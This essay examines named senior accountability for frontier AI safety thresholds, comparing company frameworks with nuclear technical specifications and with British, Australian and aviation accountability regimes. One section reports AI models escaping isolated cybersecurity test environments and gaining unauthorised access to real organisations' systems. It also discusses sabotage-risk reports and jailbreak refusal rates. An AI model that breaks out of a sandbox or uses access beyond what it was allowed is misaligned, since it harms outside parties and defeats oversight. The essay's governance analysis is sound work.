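# Named Senior Accountability for AI Safety Thresholds

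## What it means for a named person to answer for a safety threshold

Under named senior accountability, an organisation names one senior person in advance to answer for keeping a particular safety rule. Banking, nuclear power, offshore drilling, medicines and aviation all have versions of it. In artificial intelligence (AI), companies have written most of the rules for themselves. These rules set the levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards and limit what a system may do while it runs. It is not always clear who has to answer when one of them fails.

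The companies concerned are the few that develop frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company safety policies, used "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because that standard rises as the technology improves, a company that stops improving its models can cease to be a frontier AI company.

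A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on its thresholds, its safeguards and who decides. METR, a research group that helped develop the idea, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring parts. Three cover which capabilities would pose severe risk, how thoroughly to test for them and how often. Two cover safeguards, which are security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and restrictions on what users can get out of the model. Two set conditions for halting release and for halting development, and the last two cover oversight and updating the policy. Six of the twelve frameworks have every part, nine have capability thresholds, and eight have conditions for halting development.

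All twelve include something that METR counts as accountability, but METR's category covers any intention to set up internal or external oversight, and the overseer can be a committee, an outside auditor or a person. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's scorecard, found that the leading companies' newer and fuller frameworks still sometimes lack clear decision authority.

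### How a threshold works

A safety threshold is a point that a company sets in advance, at which it must take a stated action, such as strengthening safeguards, reporting or halting. A threshold based on what a model can do is a capability threshold. Thresholds are usually written as if-then rules. In the version set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

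The Carnegie essay gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting that guidance. It must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A company that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

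Nobody can test the "if" directly, because that would mean having novices build a weapon. Companies instead use easier tests, such as questions in biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that does badly on them is far from having the dangerous capability. The results can understate a model's ability, because it may do better with prompts or tools that the testers never tried. They can also overstate it, because the model may do well only by having memorised similar questions in training. A careful company therefore introduces the safeguards while the capability still looks some way off.

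The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds in sequence. The first marks the capability that could enable extreme harm if the company added no safeguards. The second marks whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further. So there are two judgments to answer for. Someone may recognise the capability too late or, separately, accept the safeguards too easily.

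The less exact a threshold is, the more judgment it takes to decide whether a model has met it. The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 accepted something similar. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that those commitments let a company define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting of use, as long as it is possible to assess whether a breach has occurred. But the UK government also conceded in its guide that the science of testing was too young to catch every risk with fixed tests, and this has changed less than one might hope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company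 cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Someone therefore has to make that judgment, and it matters more who does so than it would if the thresholds were exact.

The frameworks are about three years old. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier. California then built on the practice with SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest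 developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But some of the companies' promises have weakened. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to oversee them, but creates no new regulatory requirements. This weakening affects personal accountability because an officer can hardly answer for a promise that the company has withdrawn.

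### Four kinds of breach

A breach means passing a threshold or limit without the required action in place, or missing a required procedure. Reaching a threshold is not itself a breach, because companies expect their models to grow more capable and write the rule for when that happens. Four different things can go wrong, and there was a case of each, or something close to one, in 2026.

The most familiar case is a model that passes a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. OpenAI's Astra model is the nearest public example. At the Critical level in OpenAI's framework, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. Such a model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of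 critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it confirmed the level in *Path to Astra* and reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient by the time of release, which its *Safety overview* covers.

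OpenAI does not call this a breach, and it can fairly argue that the rule worked, because it paused some work and added controls once the evidence came in. But some work on Astra had evidently been going on without those controls, or there would have been nothing to pause. Whether that was a breach depends on whether a model reaches a threshold when it gains the capability or when the company concludes that it has.

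A safeguard can also be in place but be weaker than the rule requires. Outsiders have trouble seeing this because strength comes in degrees. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its own restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and refusals are only one of several safeguards. But OpenAI's standard, that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk, does not establish whether 91.5% is enough. Safeguards can also cover too little. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI gave this as background to a wider monitoring system and did not describe it as a missed requirement.

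A required test or report may be late or missing even when the safeguards are sound. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories, including loss of human control over an AI system. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has published no such tiers for any major release since (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI says it is confident it complies, and it did publish assessments of the same models under its separate Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replies that those assessments leave out loss of control. The law sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The allegation is unproven, but a missing tier would matter because the tier determines which safeguards OpenAI has committed to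 apply.

The remaining kind of breach can occur without a capability threshold. It happens when a system acts outside an operating limit, which is a bound on how the system may run, such as which networks it may reach. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the open internet, during tests meant to have no connection to it, and had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the failure to a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, which left open a connection that Anthropic had told the models did not exist. Anthropic began the search after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The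 Anthropic incidents are also examples of weak safeguards, because the isolation the tests relied on did not exist.

### Doing the task, answering for it and being liable for it

Different people work closest to each of these failures. Evaluators judge whether a model has a capability, security engineers build the isolation, and somebody else compiles the published report. A manager can delegate these tasks but remains accountable for them, which means having a duty to explain the outcome and bear consequences for it. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, subject experts draft the company's periodic risk report, while the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. An accountable officer is the named senior person who must answer for a given threshold, whatever their title.

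Liability is narrower than accountability because it exists only where the law creates it. It is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for damages. The task, the accountability and the liability can fall on three different parties. Under SB 53, which places its duty on the developer, an engineer might skip a required test, an executive might have to explain the omission to the board, and the company would pay the penalty. A company can also pay without anyone in it explaining much, and an officer who faces no legal penalty may still lose a bonus or a job.

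Accountability is also different from guilt. An officer may give a full account of a breach and turn out to have done nothing wrong, because the tests were sound and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the result.

### The problem of many hands

The usual argument for naming a person when the company already answers for its models starts from what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, none of them can fairly take the blame for all of it, so nobody is likely to take much. Thompson was writing about government officials, but the release of an AI model fits his description well. One team works out the threats, another designs tests for them, an outside firm may run some of those tests, and a committee reads a summary before an executive approves the release. Each can truthfully say that they did their part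 and relied on the others for the rest.

Anthropic's incidents look much like this. Neither Anthropic nor the testing firm knew that the connection was open. According to Anthropic, precautions on either side could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, reading the transcripts more thoroughly. The company concluded that many factors had contributed and that it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible. That conclusion is creditable, but it does not identify anyone whose job was to know whether the network was closed.

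Thompson argued for judging each official by what that person had caused and willed, rather than blaming whoever sits at the top or spreading the blame over the whole group. Naming an accountable officer instead settles in advance who will have to explain what happened, and the officer accepts that duty along with the post. The questions can then start before anyone has divided up the blame. Whether it is fair to punish the officer still depends on what that person knew and had the power to do.

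### The case for naming one person, and the case against

Supporters of naming one person argue that it makes the duty clear and gives someone a reason to ask awkward questions early, when it is still easy to act on the answers. They hope this would catch problems like the open network connection. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April 2026, but the company found them only in late July, after another company's trouble prompted it to look. Someone who expected to explain such a failure in person might have asked in March who had checked the connection. This is a guess about behaviour, though, and the episode does not clearly support it. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer throughout, although the post's listed duties concern the scaling policy and do not mention test networks. The argument still needs evidence that people who know they will have to answer for a failure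 look for problems sooner, and that looking sooner prevents breaches.

Critics argue that naming an accountable officer can create a scapegoat. An officer with no power to delay a release is convenient to dismiss, while the executives who pressed for the release keep their posts. Personal consequences may also encourage concealment, because the person whom bad news would hurt is often well placed to hide it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted when it published had not noticed the intrusions, so the incidents came to light because the company looked for them and disclosed them. It might have looked less hard if a discovery would have ended somebody's career. Safety specialists often recommend a "just culture", which protects honest error and its reporting but punishes recklessness and concealment, though it is unclear how well this works alongside personal penalties.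 Critics also worry that a board or regulator that sees a name beside every threshold may stop asking whether the safeguards work, although naming someone does not improve the safeguards unless that person has the information and authority to act.

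## Writing a limit that a person can be held to

An officer can be held accountable for a breach only if people can agree that one has happened. If a company's own experts look at the same data and disagree about whether a model has passed a threshold, the officer can defend either answer, and later investigators will have little except hindsight to judge by. Nuclear regulators have spent decades writing limits that leave less room for such disagreement, so their method is a good standard for judging the limits AI companies have written.

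### How a nuclear plant's limits work

Every American nuclear power plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that includes a document called the technical specifications. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, sets out what that document must contain.

The safety limits are the outermost bounds. They apply to physical quantities, such as the pressure of the water that cools the reactor, and protect the barriers that keep radioactive material in. If the plant exceeds one, the operators must shut the reactor down, and the company must notify the NRC, review what happened and record the cause. The reactor may not restart until the NRC agrees. The NRC publishes model specifications for the main reactor designs, which each plant adapts. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, the typical pressure limit is 2,735 pounds per square inch, while the reactors normally run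 at about 2,235.

Automatic equipment shuts the reactor down well before the pressure gets that high. The regulation requires the plant to choose the trip point, or "limiting safety system setting", so that the equipment corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds the safety limit. A typical setting for high pressure is 2,385. Because the shutdown is automatic, nobody has to make a decision at that moment or has a chance to argue for waiting.

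Much of the document deals with less serious faults. Pumps fail and valves leak in any large plant, and shutting down for each fault would be wasteful and carry its own risks. The specifications therefore set "limiting conditions for operation", the lowest levels of equipment and performance at which the plant may keep running normally. Each way of falling short has a required action and a completion time. Operators either fix the fault in that time or shut the reactor down.

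The Westinghouse model specification for leaking coolant is a good example. Some leakage comes from known places, such as pump seals, and operators can collect and measure it. Leakage from an unknown source is more worrying because it may come from a crack, and the specification allows one gallon a minute. It has operators check every 72 hours by accounting for all the water that has entered and left the system. If the unexplained loss is over the limit, they have four hours to bring it back within it. If they fail, they must shut the reactor down within the next six hours and have it cold within 36.

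A leak of one gallon a minute is nowhere near a disaster. The NRC's published reasoning for setting the limit there is that this is about the smallest leak a plant's instruments can detect in a reasonable time. The NRC accepted that plants would sometimes have to act on a leak that turned out to be harmless.

The four hours run from when the operators discover the leak. Operators have little to gain by not looking, because the specifications also fix how often they must check. A failed check counts as a failure to meet the limit, and so does a missed one after a grace period. OpenAI's Astra model raised the question of whether a model reaches a threshold when it gains a capability or when the company notices. In the nuclear case, the clock starts at discovery and regular checks are compulsory.

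The plant's staff must follow these figures, with a narrow exception for emergencies. To change them, the company has to apply to the NRC for a licence amendment and supply the analysis to support it.

A person can be held to this limit because it is measurable, it requires a particular action by a set time, and the person it binds cannot change it. A shift supervisor who ran the reactor for two days with an unexplained leak of two gallons a minute could not call it a matter of judgment. Without the deadline, the supervisor could say that repairs were under way. A supervisor who could revise the figure might raise the limit to two gallons.

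### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The fullest public record of an AI company applying one of its own thresholds concerns AI that does AI research. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Every other dangerous capability might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for it.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that its pace doubles. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for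 an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Applying this test takes judgment as well as measurement. The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. People can reasonably differ over what is plausible, substantial or likely. The baseline is also hard to estimate, because Anthropic now has to work out how fast research would go without tools that its researchers use every day.

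Anthropic has repeatedly changed the wording of its threshold for AI research, which it added in October 2024 and split in two in March 2025. In a version history entry for the policy dated 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds. But the company conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, because Anthropic did much of what crossing the threshold would have required without first settling whether the model had crossed it.

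Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is normally the harder test to meet because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. Anthropic said on its website that the April changes did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

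The July revision addressed a different case, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold without AI tools, and that the tools bring it back to ninefold. By Anthropic's way of counting, AI has doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, even though progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because such a trend might well continue steadily and the threshold is meant for the start of runaway improvement. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

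Anthropic's two decisions are both defensible, but each made the threshold harder to meet than the other reading would have. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission. The officer who applies the threshold therefore also helps to write it. A nuclear operator could not do the same, although nothing here suggests bad faith.

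### Was the threshold crossed?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the latest revision took effect. The company concluded that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the main documents, quotes the report's estimate that AI was speeding up progress "by less than a factor of 2".

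METR, the research group that compared the companies' frameworks, reviewed that part of the report with access to the private version. It had done the same for the February report, when METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

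A figure of 1.97 is just under a limit of 2, but the measurement is far from precise. METR carried out a broader study at the same time, based on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined scale of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. If a leak gauge had that much error and the limit fell in the middle of the error range, operators could read it every hour and still not know whether they had to shut down.

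Better measurement would still leave room for disagreement about the baseline. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025. If that is right, those fast months may belong in the baseline, and the company would have to go faster still to double it. If AI had already contributed significantly by then, those months do not belong in the baseline, and the threshold is closer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Experts with unusual access came to different answers, which the UK government, in its guide, had hoped specific thresholds would prevent.

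Outsiders do not have the same information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other companies how to speed up. That is a serious reason, particularly for this threshold, but the redactions still mean that the public has to take the company's word on whether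 it has passed its own limit.

Anthropic then changed its answer while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner traces one paragraph through three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in its technical report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, because the report dealt with a single model and the announcement with where the research is heading.

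The policy allows this, since Anthropic counts a doubling that it will "observe or expect". Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores come in after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the trend to show up may act too late. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic reached this conclusion later than it should have. The nuclear specifications also aim at early action, but they do so by setting a low limit, at a leak that is harmless but large enough to measure.

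### What had to happen next

A nuclear specification lists the required action beside the limit. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic says that as a company it plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically, improve its own search for jailbreaks, and publish risk reports with outside review. Several of these were under way before November. None has a deadline that starts when the company meets the threshold.

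The policy sets deadlines elsewhere. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and it has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already covered. Those 30 days also start only when the company makes that determination, which has no deadline.

One firm duty may not apply yet. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one it has concluded crosses the automated research threshold. In November it concluded that it had met the threshold because of models still to come. On a plain reading, a company can therefore be past the threshold without having any model that requires the review. METR did its reviews anyway because Anthropic agreed to them, but an officer could hardly be in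 breach for skipping them.

In the prospectus, Anthropic added that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced new measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones and had delayed its next model. Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards legislation he was proposing, not as the action the threshold required.

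### The commitment to pause

Until February 2026, the required action in Anthropic's policy was much plainer. The company had to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. An outsider could still have disputed what "adequate" meant, but not that the company had to pause without adequate safeguards.

When it dropped that commitment, Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

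Anthropic keeps part of the commitment, with conditions. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. The company warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An officer could not breach that promise, because it depends entirely on what the company believes.

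Critics had questioned Anthropic's changes to its commitments even before the rewrite. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define each safety level by the time it reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic answered that a revision in October 2024 had superseded the promise and that it did have capability thresholds for the next level. It did not have the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Obsolete questioned the value of a commitment that a company could withdraw without public scrutiny.

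In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the same blog, Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the August 2026 report. He expects any leading AI company that crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find a way round it. He also expects companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold. He would still like them to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count. For personal accountability he is surely right, because an officer who may decide which crossings count is again giving an opinion.

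Anthropic's argument about competitors is a strong case against pausing alone, but a weaker one for letting each company decide when its promises no longer apply. Nuclear operators compete with other sources of power, yet they cannot drop a limit because a rival is less careful. They can accept this partly because the same regulator holds other nuclear operators to similar rules. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that government, academia and civil society help set and oversee AI thresholds, so that companies do not decide alone what is safe enough. Anthropic largely agrees, and writes that having third parties govern all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry.

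### The case for looser limits

The main objection to AI companies writing their limits as nuclear plants do is that nobody knows enough yet. Engineers understand how pressure bursts a pipe, but no comparable theory links a score on a research benchmark to a catastrophe. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI risk management could take decades to mature through research alone, so companies should publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, much as they do with early versions of products. He suggests that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have left open.

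Anthropic's early experience gives this some support. The first version of its policy was more exact than the current one, requiring tests every three months and a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer because nobody could predict the buffer with confidence. The three-month schedule had also pushed teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic extended the interval to six months and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, because it decided that the capability, at the level first set, did not call for stronger safeguards.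 If Anthropic had been unable to change its rules, it would have had to spend money and effort on that one for little benefit.

These drawbacks are real, but Anthropic could find and report a three-day delay only because the rule was exact. A breach of a duty to make a convincing argument can't be measured that precisely. Looser rules may lead to better tests while leaving an officer accountable for less.

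Nuclear specifications also go out of date, and the NRC has changed them without handing the job to the operators. In 1995, after the specifications had filled up with minor requirements, it adopted criteria for which limiting conditions belonged in them. It also lets some plants use a model of the plant's risk to calculate longer completion times, up to 30 days. The NRC approves the method in advance, so the supervisor on duty has some flexibility, but only within that method. Because the science is young, there is good reason to revise AI safety limits often, but that doesn't mean the company bound by them should have the last word on each revision.

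Some parts of an AI policy do not depend on the immature part of the science. Companies may not know how to measure a doubling of progress, but they can set the dates of tests, the number of days between a result and a decision, and what happens when the result is unclear. A rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold unless the company can rule it out would remove much of the dispute over figures like 1.97. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra when it restricted work on the model before confirming its level. Such a rule would cause some unnecessary delays, as similar rules do for nuclear plants.

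Anthropic can write exact goals. In February 2026 it set a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public bug bounty together, with a written comparison as the test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. However, the company classes such goals as public aims, not hard commitments, and it can change them. For another goal, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, though it still planned to complete the first phase of the work.

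The 14-day wait announced in November is also nearly exact. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. People could argue about which models advance the frontier, but an officer who let researchers use one for such research on the tenth day would clearly be in breach. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so the company can end it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that 14 days is far too short to make much difference to the danger. Exact wording does not help with that objection. A company that knows it will have to keep a limit has a reason to choose an easy one, which is another argument for having someone else set the limit.

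## Building the role: a written duty, the power to stop work, and independence

Even a well-written limit needs someone accountable for it, and a job title alone does not establish who that is. In several older industries, the law defines a post with this responsibility. Banking has the most detailed rules for writing down the duty, while hospitals, drug makers and offshore drillers have more experience of giving one person the power to stop work.

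### How British banks write the duty down

The problem of many hands was severe in British banking. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for the failures of the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime followed in 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. The regime's purpose, according to the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026), is to identify the right senior decision-makers and make sure they know what they are accountable for.

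Under the regime, the FCA publishes a list of 21 "prescribed responsibilities", such as countering financial crime, looking after clients' money and protecting the independence of the staff who monitor risk. A firm must assign every applicable responsibility to a senior manager, normally the most senior person in charge of that area, and make clear who holds which. A senior manager must also answer for the firm's compliance with the regime itself.

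A list like this covers only the duties that regulators thought of, so banks also have to assign responsibility for their own activities, business areas and management functions. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank brings these statements together in a "management responsibilities map".

Under the FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, the management responsibilities map names the firm's senior people and shows their duties, who reports to whom, and how the firm fits into its corporate group. The map can be long, though a single sheet may be enough for a small firm. It should show that there are no gaps in responsibility and include a checklist confirming that each prescribed responsibility is assigned to someone. The FCA uses the map to identify whom to talk to and who is accountable if something goes wrong.

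AI companies would gain most from copying the rule about gaps. Before the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, anyone drawing a full map of the company's activities would have had to name the person responsible for isolating test networks, or notice that nobody was. But this works only if they think to include test networks. The FCA gives firms a list of typical business activities as a prompt, and warns that it is incomplete.

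A duty can also get lost when its holder leaves. The FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material* requires a firm to take all reasonable steps to give new senior managers the information they need for the job, including any unresolved or possible breaches and any concerns that regulators have raised. The FCA wants the handover to include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures", and to set out which problems to deal with first. Such notes would suit AI thresholds, because they depend so much on judgment. For example, an officer who inherited an estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 would want to know which of its assumptions the last officer distrusted.

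The firm vets a candidate and applies to the regulator, which can approve the appointment, refuse it or attach conditions. A senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach may face a personal fine or a ban.

Britain is now making the regime lighter. According to a summary from the legal publisher Chambers, firms used to have 12 weeks to both apply for and receive approval for a new senior manager. Since April 2026 they have had 12 weeks just to apply, and the candidate can do the job until the regulator decides. Firms also have up to six months to report changes to their statements and maps. The law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* describes a shared aim of halving the regime's burden, which will take further legislation. In its *PS26/6* summary, the consultancy Forvis Mazars expects that legislation to repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities.

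These changes all keep the named person, but the regulator's copy of a map may now be six months out of date. That would be a long time at an AI company. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its scaling policy once and revised it twice in the first seven months of 2026.

### Why British banks have no separate AI officer

The British regulators also consulted on whether banks should name a senior manager for AI, and decided against it. Noon (2026), in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, reports that most of the feedback opposed a separate responsibility. The regulators instead confirmed that whoever is accountable for a business area is also accountable for the AI used in it. For example, the manager responsible for decisions on personal loans is accountable for the model that helps make them, even if the manager's job description hasn't changed.

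This seems right for a bank. The head of lending knows far more about lending than a general AI officer would, and might pay less attention to the model's faults if someone else were officially responsible for them. Noon, who advises company boards, reports that many organisations have an AI policy but nobody who could say, without checking, who is accountable for a particular system. Naming one AI officer for the whole bank could easily leave that problem unsolved.

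The argument is weaker for a company that builds frontier models. Research, security and product teams each hold part of the evidence on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and none of their managers is the obvious person to decide, so the company probably needs one officer responsible for that decision. The British approach still makes sense for the safeguards, because the head of security can answer for protecting the model's weights and the head of product for the restrictions on users.

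### Australia's register and aviation's control of the money

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. The country's two financial regulators, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), explain it in their draft guidance, *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026). As in Britain, the duties of a firm's "accountable persons" must together cover the whole business, and large institutions must file a statement for each person and a map. Each accountable person signs their statement to confirm that it is accurate and that they understand their obligations.

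Under the guidance, regulators will probably treat changing someone's accountability from "ensure" to "oversight" as a material change, which the firm has to report within 30 days. The distinction would matter just as much in AI. An officer who must ensure that testing happens has to explain why if it doesn't, while one who only oversees testing may have done enough by reading a monthly summary.

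Australia differs most from Britain in how accountable persons get the job. The firm declares a person suitable, usually through the chair of a board committee, and registration takes effect 21 days after a complete application, without the regulators' approval. The regulators can disqualify a person who later breaches their obligations, and can also order the firm to reallocate responsibilities. The Australian system would be easier to set up for AI than the British one, because a regulator might struggle to judge who is fit to decide what a model can do. But an unsuitable person can hold the post until something goes wrong.

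Aviation rules put more emphasis on money. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements* requires every airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that it can finance all its activities and carry them out according to the rules. For organisations that manage aircraft maintenance, the Authority's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* adds a duty to make all necessary resources available. The American rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 5.25*, is more direct. It requires an airline's "accountable executive" to have final authority over operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for safety.

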